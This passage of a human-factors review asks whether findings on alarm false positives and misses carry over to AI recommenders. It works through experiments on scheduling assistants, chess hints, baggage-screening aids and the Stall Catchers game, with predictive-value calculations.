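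The other half of the students worked with a system that was less accurate than they were. They used it too, which Wiczorek and Meyer count as misuse. But the contingent criterion model suggests that using a less accurate system is a mistake only if people give it too much weight. If the system's errors are independent of the student's, advice from a system with a d′ of 1.05 can raise the student's d′ from 1.68 to about 1.9.

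### Silence, interruption and an explicit "no"

A collision warning is silent almost all the time, and drivers do not keep track of the silences. A recommender that answers "absent" when it finds nothing gives its user a claim to check. If silence partly explains why people notice false alarms more than misses, the difference should be smaller for such a recommender, and its misses should reduce reliance more than an alarm's misses do. Many recommenders, however, only imply a negative answer. A diagnostic program that lists pneumonia and bronchitis has not explicitly ruled out a blood clot in the lung, and a clinician might not notice the omission.

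People who rely on an alarm usually look at something else. In Sorkin and Woods's analysis, the person may examine the data once the monitor has alerted them. A clinician who asks for advice about a patient is already thinking about that patient and looking at the evidence, so a wrong "absent" should be easier to catch than an alarm's miss. But the clinician won't necessarily catch it. Skitka's students followed directives that their gauges contradicted.

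False alarms interrupt other work, and part of the cry-wolf effect may be a response to the interruptions. According to Wickens and Colcombe, an alarm's threshold sets both the ratio of alarms to silences and the ratio of false alarms to misses. A low threshold therefore makes an alarm both less believable and more disruptive. Dixon's false-alarm-prone alarm sounded nine times as often as the miss-prone one. A recommender that comments on every case produces the same number of messages at any threshold. If people ignore alarms because the PPV is low, they should also discount this recommender's positive advice when its PPV is low, but they have no such reason to discount it if they ignore alarms because they are tired of being interrupted.

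Experiments on AI advice also often differ from alarm experiments in the order of events. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used a multi-step procedure, which typically lets people make their own judgement before they see the advice. The contingent criterion model assumes that the system's output comes first. This difference may not matter much, since Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier work in which people depended on an aid to a similar degree whether they saw its output before or after making their own judgement.

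### Rare conditions and common ones

Alarms mostly monitor for rare events, whereas people often consult a recommender because they already suspect something. A clinician who asks whether a patient with a cough and fever has pneumonia is asking about a fairly likely condition. Shifting the balance between false positives and misses therefore has different effects in a recommender than in an alarm.

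The detector with a d′ of 3.29 had a PPV of only 16% at a base rate of 1%. The comparison here uses the same detector but raises the base rate to 50%. The last two rows of the table show how often an ideal user with a d′ of 1.68 would agree with each output, assuming that the user's evidence is independent of the detector's and that both errors are equally bad.

| | 1% base rate, 5% false-alarm rate | 1% base rate, 1% false-alarm rate | 50% base rate, 5% false-alarm rate | 50% base rate, 1% false-alarm rate |
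|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 16% | 46% | 95% | 99% |
| NPV | 99.95% | 99.83% | 95% | 86% |
| Agrees with "present" | 10% | 45% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Agrees with "absent" | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99% | 92% |

When the condition is rare, raising the threshold increases the PPV by 30 points and hardly changes the NPV. When the condition is common, the same change increases the PPV by only about four points and cuts the NPV by nine or ten. Raising the threshold should therefore mainly increase compliance when the condition is rare and mainly reduce reliance when it is common. An experimenter who tested a recommender at a base rate of 50% and recorded only how often people accepted "present" would probably find no effect, even if compliance did depend on the PPV and reliance on the NPV.

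The measured effect also depends on how a study defines compliance. For an ideal user, the shift in threshold after the system advises "present", compared with working alone, is ln(H/F) / d′, where H and F are the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate. The base rate cancels out. A study that measures compliance as this shift could therefore find the same effect at both base rates, while a study that counts accepted recommendations would find a large effect at one and almost none at the other. But the shift would be hard to measure in practice when people accept 99% of recommendations.

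Laboratory results on alarms look more useful for recommenders than for real alarms in one respect. The typical laboratory base rate of about half is closer to the odds in a clinician's uncertain diagnosis than to a driver's chance of a crash. But some recommenders deal with rare conditions, such as a program that reads screening scans for cancer, which has the same base-rate problem as a collision warning even if its output is worded as advice.

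### The cost of checking and of undoing

In the chemical plant, people who could check an alarm mostly stopped ignoring alarms. Checking is often easier with a recommender, because the person already has the case in front of them. The effect of this is easy to calculate if a check always reveals the truth. Let K be the cost of checking, F the cost of an unnecessary response and M the cost of a missed condition. After "present", checking is the cheapest choice when

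K/M < PPV < 1 − K/F

If wrongly accepting or wrongly ignoring an output is 10 times as bad as having to check it, a person should check whenever the positive predictive value (PPV) is between 10% and 90%. Below this range they should ignore the output, and above it they should accept it without checking. If either error is only 2.5 times as bad as checking, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

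When checking takes little effort, a large change in PPV may not alter what a sensible person does. The detector's two PPVs at a 1% base rate are both inside the wider range, so a person should check every "present" in either case. They would make 590 checks in 10,000 cases at the lower threshold and 182 at the higher one, but their decisions would be equally good once they had checked. An experiment that measured only final decisions would miss the work that false positives create.

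An error does less harm if people can easily undo it. A user can delete a meeting that a scheduling assistant wrongly added to a calendar, but may not learn of one that it failed to add. Suppose an unnecessary response now counts as a loss of only 2, while a miss still counts as 10 and a check as 1. A person should then check the output when the PPV is between 10% and 50%, and accept it without checking when the PPV is higher. So they could tolerate an assistant that often gives false positives without having misjudged its accuracy. An operation is harder to undo, so at the same PPV a surgeon should be much more careful about a recommendation to operate.

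Advice can also be harder to check than an alarm. A driver can check an alarm by looking up at the road, but a doctor may need a biopsy to check a suspected tumour, and nobody can check a ten-year forecast today. Someone with no independent way to judge a recommendation is in the same position as students who had to accept or ignore alarms without being able to check them.

### When the system recommends A and B is right

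The case for applying findings about alarms to advice is weakest when a system chooses among several options. Suppose a program that chooses among three treatments recommends A for a patient who needs B. The error is neither an ordinary false positive, because the patient does need treatment, nor a miss, because the program did not indicate that nothing was wrong. It fits these categories only if we treat the choice as three yes/no questions, one about whether each treatment is right. The program's output is then a false positive for A, a miss for B, and a correct "no" for C.

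Imagine that the program advises on 100 patients, of whom 50 need A, 30 need B and 20 need C. It recommends A for 65 patients, B for 22 and C for 13, and it is wrong about 26 of them. Its errors might look like this:

| Question | False positives | Misses | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A right? | 19 | 4 | 71% |
| Is B right? | 5 | 13 | 77% |
| Is C right? | 2 | 9 | 85% |
| Total | 26 | 26 | – |

The totals match because each wrong recommendation adds one false positive and one miss. This holds for any program that must pick exactly one of several options when exactly one is right. Such a program can be false-positive-prone about a particular option, as this one is about A, but no tuning can make it false-positive-prone overall.

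By the same argument, doctors should still become warier of "A" than of "C", but they would have to remember a separate track record for each treatment. That may be manageable with three treatments. If a program can suggest hundreds of diagnoses, most users would see each one too rarely to learn its PPV, and they might rely on a general impression of the program's accuracy instead. The error balance would then no longer matter. If one of the options is "no treatment", some errors are again ordinary false positives or misses, while others, such as recommending "A" when the patient needs "C", are neither.

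Some choices between two options have no answer that naturally means "signal present". In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, orange counted as the signal only because the analysis required one. People fell short of the ideal shift by similar amounts after "orange" and "blue". Fear of missing something is one explanation for why false alarms sometimes reduce reliance, but it can't apply when neither answer means that something is wrong.

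Recommenders can also attach a confidence rating to their advice, and each rating then has its own PPV. People who used the ratings could discount weak recommendations and still follow strong ones, so false positives with low ratings would do less harm. But people may ignore the ratings. Bartlett and McCarley's aid raised people's d′ by 0.48 when it displayed a numerical rating of its evidence and by 0.55 when it gave only a colour. Their paper *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* also reports disappointing results from changing how an aid presents its answer. Some earlier experiments did find that graded warnings helped, so we can't assume that people always reduce graded advice to a yes or a no.

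### Warnings, diagnoses and proposed actions

"Alarm" and "recommender" describe how a system presents its output, but systems also differ in which part of a person's work they take over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages that a machine can assist: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. At each stage, the machine can do a little of the work or nearly all of it.

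An alarm belongs mainly to the analysis stage, because it indicates what is going on. A program that proposes a diagnosis also belongs there, so it is more like an alarm than the word "recommender" suggests. A program that proposes a treatment belongs to the decision stage. Its proposal can be wrong because it rests on a mistaken assessment of the patient's condition, or because the patient would rather avoid the side effects. A doctor who rejects the treatment for the second reason has learned little about the program's ability to detect disease. Similarly, drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment did not lose confidence in a system whose unnecessary alarms they could understand.

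Many systems both warn and advise. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system, for example, can warn of another plane and tell the pilot to climb. The warning can be right while the proposed action is wrong, so the system has separate error rates for its warnings and its advice. A pilot who sees the other plane and descends instead has complied in Meyer's sense, by acting as though the hazard is present, but has not followed the advice. An experimenter who recorded only whether the pilot climbed would count this as a rejection of the alarm.

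Moving to a later stage may also make people less able to notice errors. According to lecture slides from NASA, a higher degree of automation helps more when the system is right but causes greater problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation. Someone who receives a finished decision may not form their own view of the case, and without one they can't easily recognise a false positive. They might then follow bad advice for a long time, whereas an alarm user would have looked, found nothing and become more sceptical. Showing people how the system works can reduce these problems, according to the slides, and that would make its errors easier to learn from.

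The argument for transfer and the differences above suggest where experiments on recommenders should find the alarm pattern. These are predictions:

| Condition | Transfer more likely | Transfer less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Type of answer | "Present" or "absent" for one condition | One choice among many options |
| Feedback | People soon learn whether each output was right | Outcomes arrive late or never |
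| Base rate, for compliance | The condition is rare, so the threshold changes the PPV a lot | The condition is common, so the PPV stays high |
| Base rate, for reliance | The condition is common, so the threshold changes the NPV a lot | The condition is rare, so the NPV stays high |
| Checking | Slow, costly or impossible | Quick and conclusive, so people check whatever the PPV |
| Acting on a false positive | Costly and hard to undo | Cheap and easy to undo |
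| Timing | The advice interrupts other work | The advice concerns the case already at hand |

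## Does the same system work differently as an alert and as a recommendation?

The systems in those predictions differ in many ways, so a more direct test would keep the task and the detector the same and change only how people receive the output. Researchers have run experiments roughly like this since at least 1990, but few compare an actual alarm with actual advice. Most compare a display that describes the situation with one that recommends an action. In several of them, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong descriptions. It is hard to tell whether recommending an action caused the extra harm, because the two displays usually also contained different information.

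### Describing the situation or recommending an action

Crocoll and Coury tested this in 1990 with people who had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some received the system's identification of an aircraft, and others received a recommended action. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong identifications.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the plane. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that recommended how to handle it. Both displays helped when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with none, and those with the command display did worst. Inaccurate information also did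 more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

A plausible reason is that people can check a description more easily than an instruction. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail, for example, call for nearly opposite responses. If a display wrongly indicates ice on the tail, the pilot can compare that with how the plane is handling. A pilot told only to change the flaps has to work out what the system has assumed before they can question it, and may not have time.

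Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman also compared levels of reliability in 2007. Eighteen people did a simulated military task in which they chose which unit should engage which target. One version of the aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended engagements. When the aid was 80% reliable, its errors reduced accuracy more in the versions that made recommendations. When it was 60% reliable, errors reduced accuracy in all versions. Perhaps people at 80% trusted the recommendations enough to accept them without looking at the underlying data, and so followed more of the wrong ones.

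Whether a recommendation is still worth having depends on how often it is wrong. In an invented example, a correct description gains 8 points compared with having no aid and a wrong one loses 10, while a correct recommendation gains 10 and a wrong one loses 30. The description is then useful if it is right more than 56% of the time, and the recommendation if it is right more than 75% of the time. But if the two are equally reliable, the recommendation is better than the description only when they are right more than 91% of the time. A designer who tested both at 80% reliability would therefore be right to choose the description, and one who tested them at 95% would be right to choose the recommendation.

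These experiments are less informative about false positives and misses. In the military task, a wrong recommendation typically named the wrong pairing of unit and target, which is like recommending treatment A to a patient who needs B. The results show how much harm errors do, but not whether people would respond differently to false positives than to misses.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

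A 2014 meta-analysis in the journal *Human Factors* combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree means the system does more of the work at one stage or takes over a later stage. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance. The correlation is 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step.

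The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down, across nine. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. The correlations were stronger in the six experiments in which the aid moved from analysing information to choosing actions, including the three described above, at 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown.

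The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence against recommendations than it looks. The meta-analysis lists results for each experiment, and only two of the six have a value for performance after a breakdown. Those two don't include Crocoll and Coury's, Sarter and Schroeder's or Rovira's. The researchers also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly and ignored the size of the difference. In an experiment with two conditions, even a small significant difference therefore produces a correlation of 1 or −1.

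In these nine experiments, the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand, which is also different from getting a wrong recommendation. Someone might be slow to take over and still be good at spotting bad advice. The meta-analysis grouped errors from following wrong advice with questionnaires and other tests of "situation awareness", a person's grasp of what is going on. The average correlation for situation awareness was −0.29, and four of the 11 experiments found no relationship.

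Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. They think researchers should instead build principles from observations of complex work. Their doubt seems too pessimistic for a task as simple as accepting or rejecting a diagnosis, but more reasonable for a control room.

One later experiment contradicts the lumberjack pattern even on a simple task. Liechty (2019), in *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, had 60 people look for a knife in images of luggage shown for a quarter of a second to three seconds. They worked without help, with a cue that marked where a knife might be, or with a recommendation to "stop" or "pass" the bag. When the aids were 90% reliable, both helped people tell bags with knives from bags without them, but the cue helped more. When the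 aids were 60% reliable, neither helped. If a higher degree of automation improves routine performance, the recommendation should have helped more than the cue.

Liechty also separated how quickly people processed an image from the best accuracy they could reach with plenty of time. The location cue raised the best accuracy but did not change the speed. Liechty suggests that people used the cue to check the system's judgement within a small part of the image. With only a recommendation to stop the bag, a sceptical screener still has to search the whole bag. This fits the earlier argument that people handle unreliable output better when they can check it easily. In 2006, Wiegmann and colleagues found an advantage for location cues in a similar luggage task.

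### Flagging a chess position or revealing the move

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues came closer to comparing an alarm with advice in their 2025 paper *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games under three conditions. In some games, the software flagged critical moments without suggesting a move, which the researchers call an attention signal. In others, it showed the best move at such moments, an action signal. In the rest, players had no help.

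Both signals were better than no help. Revealing the best move improved the immediate decision more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. They played those later moves better after a flag. Flags alone gave stronger players over 70% of the benefit of revealed moves, while weaker players often needed more explicit help.

Poulidis and colleagues think that receiving the answer interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort, leaving them unprepared for what came next. A participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* admitted getting lazy and trusting the revealed moves without calculating.

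The recommended moves may also have caused some of the trouble. A chess program chooses the best move assuming that equally good moves will follow, but a human player may be unable to find them. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that such advice can therefore reduce a person's overall performance. For example, an amateur who sacrifices a piece on a computer's recommendation still has to win the game without it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could sometimes recommend a slightly weaker move that the player would know how to follow up. If the player's later moves still got worse, lost concentration would be the more likely cause.

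The advice in this experiment was highly accurate, so the results can't show how players respond to false positives. They do show that a recommendation can have a drawback even when it is right. Alarm researchers would not detect this drawback by counting false alarms and misses, nor would a study that scored only the move at which help arrived.

### Alarms that grade their certainty

A likelihood alarm has features of both an alarm and a recommender. An ordinary alarm has two states, but a likelihood alarm has several, such as "danger", "warning", "possibly safe" and "safe". It describes the situation and leaves the choice of action to the person, as an ordinary alarm does, but it also gives an assessment of every case and shows how likely that assessment is to be right, as many recommenders do.

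In theory, this could reduce the cry-wolf effect in the same way as confidence ratings on advice, because most of a detector's false positives come from borderline evidence and would fall into the "warning" category. Wickens and Colcombe thought in 2007 that the potential benefits needed more research.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested the idea on 18 graduate students who searched images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items. Thirty percent of the images contained one. The detector was 70% reliable for six students, 80% for another six and 90% for the other six. Each student did 100 trials in each of three modes: a two-message alarm, a four-message likelihood alarm and an "automated decision" mode, which hid every image that the detector judged safe.

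Zhou gives the expected number of images for each message, from which we can work out how often each message accompanied a forbidden item:

| Message | Images per 100 at 70% reliability | Share with a forbidden item | Images per 100 at 90% reliability | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-message alarm: "Danger" | 42 | 50% | 34 | 79% |
| Two-message alarm: "Safe" | 58 | 16% | 66 | 5% |
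| Likelihood alarm: "Danger" | 13 | 69% | 27 | 89% |
| Likelihood alarm: "Warning" | 29 | 41% | 7 | 43% |
| Likelihood alarm: "Possible safe" | 35 | 20% | 9 | 22% |
| Likelihood alarm: "Safe" | 23 | 9% | 57 | 2% |

Zhou describes "Danger" as having the same meaning in both alarms, but at 70% reliability its positive predictive value is 69% in the likelihood alarm and 50% in the other. The likelihood alarm labels 17 of the 21 false positives "Warning" instead. A student who complied more with "Danger" in the likelihood alarm would therefore be responding sensibly to better information, which would not show that graded alarms are more persuasive.

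The likelihood alarm gives all the information the two-message alarm does, since a student could treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". An ideal user could therefore never do worse with it. The extra detail helps more when the detector is less reliable. Someone who never looked at the images and cared equally about both errors could get 75 of 100 decisions right with the likelihood alarm, instead of 70 with the two-message alarm, at the lowest reliability, 82 instead of 80 at the middle one, and 91 instead of 90 at the highest.

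The students did not follow this pattern closely. The two alarms gave similar results at 70% and 80% reliability, but at 90% the likelihood alarm was clearly worse. Students' sensitivity (d′) with the likelihood alarm was 1.87, below the detector's 2.56. With the two-message alarm, they did about 11% better than the detector. Zhou suggests that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion when simply following the detector would have worked well.

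That may be right, but with six students at each level, one or two confused people could have produced the result. Zhou also excluded a student for being less accurate than the detector, which is a problem because the main finding is that a group fell below the detector. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with larger experiments, such as those of Bartlett and McCarley, where graded cues worked about as well as yes/no ones. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, the same researchers found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's discrimination, so a highly reliable aid does not usually make people worse. The evidence that graded certainty harms people is weak, so the more cautious reading is that they often fail to benefit from it.

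Zhou left the automated decision mode out of the accuracy analysis because students using it saw only some of the images. The mode made the same judgements as the two-message alarm, but students could not overrule a "safe". It would have let through nine of every 30 forbidden items at 70% reliability and three at 90%. In their comments, students with the 70% reliable detector called this unacceptable, while those with the 90% reliable one gave the mode their highest trust ratings. Only one of the 15 comparisons of trust ratings was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance. Still, the comments suggest that people care whether they can catch a system's misses, as well as how many it makes.

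### Recommendations and the evidence people require

Form can also change how much evidence people require before they conclude that something is present. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was among them. The AI help came from GPT-4 outputs, which the researchers selected to be 70% accurate. People did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. One group had no help, and the other four had different kinds:

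| Help | Change in threshold, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

A negative number means that people needed less evidence to report a theme. Thresholds fell further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten for people given a recommendation alone or with an explanation. Overall accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

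Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations shift people's thresholds but tools for exploring evidence do not. Their conclusion is convincing for the recommendation with an explanation, but less so for the plain recommendation. The difference of 0.10 between the plain recommendation and the exploration tools could be due to chance, even though only one of the two differed significantly from having no help. Each change has a standard error of 0.06, and the difference between them has about the same standard error if the groups were of similar size.

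Whether the shift was a bias is also debatable. The statistical model put the baseline threshold at 1.16, where zero means leaning neither way, so people were very reluctant to report a theme. At this threshold, someone with a d′ of 1 (a value chosen for illustration) would find about 25% of real themes and accept about 5% of false ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 raises these figures to about 37% and 9%, which is an improvement if themes are present half of the time and both errors are equally bad. In a criminal investigation, Benk and Miller's own example, the extra false accusations might matter more than the extra matches.

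The balance of the system's errors may explain part of the shift. If the AI reported themes more often than these cautious people did, following its advice only some of the time would be enough to lower their measured threshold. A recommender that rarely reported themes might have raised it. Benk and Miller measured one threshold per person in each phase, combining responses to "present" and "absent", so their results can't show whether people treated the two outputs differently. The group without recommendations did not have an alarm, because the system gave them material to think about but no verdict.

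### Is it the form or the information?

A chess player in a position with 30 legal moves still has 30 to choose from after a flag, but only one after the software has revealed the best move. It would be astonishing if the second kind of help did not have a larger immediate effect. The same problem affects most of these comparisons, though the recommendation is not always the more informative form:

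| Experiment | Forms compared | Difference in information |
|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Schroeder | Status display and command display | One describes the icing, the other gives a response to it |
| Liechty | Location cue and "stop" or "pass" | Only the cue shows where to look |
| Poulidis and colleagues | Flag and best move | The best move includes everything in the flag and adds the answer |
| Zhou | Two messages and four messages | The four messages add the detector's confidence |
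| Benk and Miller | Recommendation and exploration tools | Only the recommendation includes a verdict |

A recommendation can contain more information about what to do, and less about what is happening, than an alert. Suppose a program recommends the same antibiotic for two different infections. A doctor who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which infection the program has detected, so she cannot check the diagnosis against the patient's symptoms. This could make wrong recommendations more harmful than wrong descriptions, even if people have no special tendency to obey instructions. Showing the diagnosis alongside the recommendation would fix this.

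Isolating the effect of form requires a task in which each state of the world calls for exactly one action. In the chemical plant experiments, a faulty container always needed reworking. A "faulty" light and a "rework this container" message would therefore contain the same information and have the same PPV and NPV. A perfectly rational user would respond to both in the same way, so any difference in behaviour would come from the form.

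Bartlett and McCarley's cue-format experiments came fairly close to testing this, and their null result is some reason to think that presentation matters less than information. But the experiments left out several features that might make an alarm and a recommendation feel different. Participants judged the colour of dots and didn't have to act on their answers, nothing interrupted them, and a wrong answer did no harm.

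Wiczorek and Meyer's comparison of a cancer alarm with a tissue-sorting aid comes closest to testing a system's form (alarm or recommendation) together with its balance of false positives and misses. If the result is reliable, the effect of each depends on the other, so researchers can't measure the two effects separately and add them up. A larger version would present the same detector's output to some people as an alarm and to others as a recommendation. Each form would have one setting prone to false positives and one prone to misses, and the scenario, colours and penalties for errors would stay the same.

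## Does changing a recommender's error balance reproduce the alarm pattern?

The easier part of that experiment is to give everyone a recommender with the same accuracy and vary only how its errors divide into false positives and misses. If the alarm pattern transfers, false positives should mainly reduce compliance and misses should mainly reduce reliance. The experiments so far give this prediction weak support at best. In one, people preferred the recommender that made more false positives. In another, people rejected false positives more often than misses, but mainly because false positives were the errors they could spot themselves.

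### An email assistant with too many suggestions

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built a scheduling assistant for a mock email inbox. It highlighted sentences that it classed as meeting requests, and clicking on a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. When it missed a request, the user had to enter the date and time by hand. Each participant handled 20 emails. The researchers fixed the assistant's outputs in advance, so that both versions were right about exactly half of the emails:

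| | False-positive-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Requests highlighted | 5 | 5 |
| Other emails left alone | 5 | 5 |
| False positives | 8 | 2 |
| Misses | 2 | 8 |
| PPV | 38% | 71% |
| NPV | 71% | 38% |
| Expected accuracy before use (0–10) | 7.61 | 7.50 |
| Perceived accuracy after use (0–10) | 7.09 | 5.75 |
| Acceptance after use (1–7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |

Kocielnik and colleagues found that their 325 participants were more willing to use and recommend the false-positive-prone version than the miss-prone one. Participants thought the first was right about 71% of the time and the second about 58%. The researchers had expected people to prefer the miss-prone version, in line with a common belief among designers that a wrong suggestion annoys people while a missed one goes unnoticed. That belief is much the same as the salience explanation for alarms.

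Kocielnik and colleagues hypothesize that users recovered more easily from false positives than from misses. A user could ignore a wrong highlight after a glance, but a missed request meant reading the email more carefully and entering the meeting by hand. This explanation fits the earlier calculation about errors that take little effort to undo, but it remains a hypothesis because the study did not vary the effort of recovery.

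The counts don't fit it very well. Both versions correctly highlighted five requests, so both saved their users from typing in five meetings. The false-positive-prone version also made users dismiss eight wrong highlights instead of two, so its benefit over having no assistant was slightly smaller than the other version's. Its users had less typing left to do only because their emails contained seven meeting requests, while the other group's contained 13.

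Suppose both groups had instead received the same 20 emails, ten of them requests. With the same numbers of errors, the false-positive-prone version would have correctly highlighted eight requests and the miss-prone version two. The first would then have saved four times as much typing, and the effort of recovering from errors would be a good reason to prefer it. So the explanation could well be right about a real change of threshold, even though this experiment is poor evidence for it. A better test would make false positives harder to recover from than misses, for example by having the assistant send invitations without asking. If recovery effort matters, people should then prefer the miss-prone version.

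The wording of the accuracy question may also have contributed. Its scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meeting". People could reasonably have answered with the share of requests that the assistant caught, which was 71% for one version and 38% for the other. If they did, their ratings reflected a real difference between the versions, not a misjudgment of accuracy.

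Disappointment also seems to have lowered acceptance of the miss-prone version. Before starting, some participants saw one of three brief introductions, which gave the assistant's accuracy, showed examples of its decisions or let them adjust its threshold with a slider. Without an introduction, average acceptance was 6.02 for the false-positive-prone version and 4.56 for the miss-prone one. With an introduction, the averages were 5.57 and 5.23. The groups without an introduction had only 21 and 23 people, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that people resent misses less when they expect an imperfect assistant.

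None of these ratings measures compliance in Meyer's sense. A person can be glad to have an assistant and still dismiss most of its highlights, and users of the false-positive-prone version should have dismissed eight out of 13. Kocielnik and colleagues don't report how often each group acted on a highlight, so their result doesn't contradict the prediction that false positives reduce compliance. It does count against "avoid false alarms" as a general design rule, at least for suggestions that people can dismiss at a glance. The researchers limit their advice to such systems and say that designers of cancer screening, for instance, should consider the consequences of each error instead.

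### Three advisers with the same accuracy

In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recorded what 58 players of the online game Stall Catchers did with the advice. Volunteers play the game to help with Alzheimer's research. They watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and judge whether the blood in a marked vessel is flowing or stalled.

After 20 practice videos, the volunteers judged 40 videos alone. They then judged 40 with a simulated AI assistant, learning the right answer after each one, and finally 40 with the assistant but without feedback. Half of the vessels in each stage were stalled. The assistant gave explicit advice on every video, with a small robot pointing to "Flowing" or "Stalled" before the volunteer answered. Every version of the assistant was right about 30 of the 40 videos in a stage, but different volunteers had versions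 with different error balances.

These counts are enough to work out what Meyer's analysis predicts. The volunteers working alone identified 57% of stalled vessels and 75% of flowing ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.85. The table shows how often the contingent criterion model predicts an ideal user with this d′ would follow each kind of advice, if the user's errors were independent of the assistant's. The figures for the volunteers combine the percentages that Inkpen and colleagues report for the final stage, and could be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

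| | False-positive-prone | Balanced | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives and misses in 40 videos | 9 and 1 | 5 and 5 | 1 and 9 |
| PPV | 68% | 75% | 92% |
| NPV | 92% | 75% | 68% |
| Ideal user follows "stalled" | 83% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| Volunteers followed "stalled" | 60% | 63% | 68% |
| Volunteers would have answered "stalled" anyway | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| Ideal user follows "flowing" | nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
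| Volunteers followed "flowing" | 87% | 76% | 75% |
| Volunteers would have answered "flowing" anyway | 74% | 67% | 65% |

Volunteers followed "stalled" less often when the assistant gave more false positives, and "flowing" less often when it had more misses. This resembles the alarm pattern, but volunteers who ignored the assistant entirely would have produced much of the same result. When an assistant calls many flowing vessels stalled, someone who reports only what they see will disagree with "stalled" more often.

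The "would have answered anyway" rows are estimates based on how well each group did alone. Advice of "stalled" raised agreement above these estimates by about 13 points for the false-positive-prone version and 15 for the miss-prone one. Advice of "flowing" raised it by about 13 and 10 points, respectively. Both differences between the versions are in the direction Meyer's analysis predicts, but they are only two or three points, and rounding alone could account for much of that. For the ideal user, the differences would be 11 points for "stalled" and eight for "flowing".

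### Users' own judgement explains most of the difference

Inkpen and colleagues found one clear difference in behaviour. Volunteers followed 32% of the wrong advice from the false-positive-prone assistant, compared with 52% from the miss-prone one. This difference may not be a cry-wolf effect, although it resembles one.

Meyer's analysis doesn't predict this difference, however. Nine of the ten errors from the false-positive-prone assistant were false positives, and nine of the ten from the miss-prone assistant were misses. The first assistant's "stalled" and the second's "flowing" are each right 68% of the time, so an ideal user should doubt them equally. By the same calculation as in the table, the ideal user would follow about 71% of the wrong advice from either assistant.

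The volunteers' unaided judgement explains the result much better. They rarely mistook a flowing vessel for a stalled one, so they could reject most false positives by looking. They often mistook a stalled vessel for a flowing one, so they tended to miss the same stalls the assistant missed. If they had ignored the assistant, they would still have agreed with about 25% of the wrong advice from the false-positive-prone version and 42% from the miss-prone one. That 17-point gap accounts for most of the 20-point difference between the two groups.

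Inkpen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend that an assistant's errors fall on cases its users judge well. If users are good at recognising flowing vessels, the assistant's errors on those matter less, but it should catch the stalled vessels that users miss.

This advice is sensible, but the experiment gives only modest evidence that it improves decisions. Accuracy rose from 68% to 77% with the false-positive-prone assistant and from 66% to 72% with each of the other two. The difference between the three versions was not statistically significant, but the researchers put the test's power at about 15%, which is how often an experiment of this size would detect true differences as large as those in the sample. The null result is therefore almost no evidence that error balance doesn't matter.

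The best evidence for matching comes from the 33 volunteers with middling accuracy when working alone:

| | False-positive-prone | Balanced | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Accuracy alone | 70% | 66% | 68% |
| Accuracy with the assistant | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| Volunteers who beat the assistant's 75% | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The gain of ten points was statistically significant and the gains of four points were not, but this doesn't show that the gains differed from each other. The reported test statistics imply that the six-point difference has a standard error of four or five points, so it could easily be due to chance. Inkpen and colleagues also report a significant effect of the assistant's version in this group (p = 0.043). But that test averages each person's accuracy before and after the assistant arrived, so it partly reflects the slightly higher starting accuracy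 of the eight people with the false-positive-prone version. A benefit from matching is plausible, but establishing it would require repeating the experiment with many more people.

The low performers, who were close to guessing on their own, improved with every version, from 51% to 67% on average. The nine high performers stayed at 88%. Neither group did measurably better with one version than another, although both groups were too small to rule out a useful difference.

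### A strength that may be a habit

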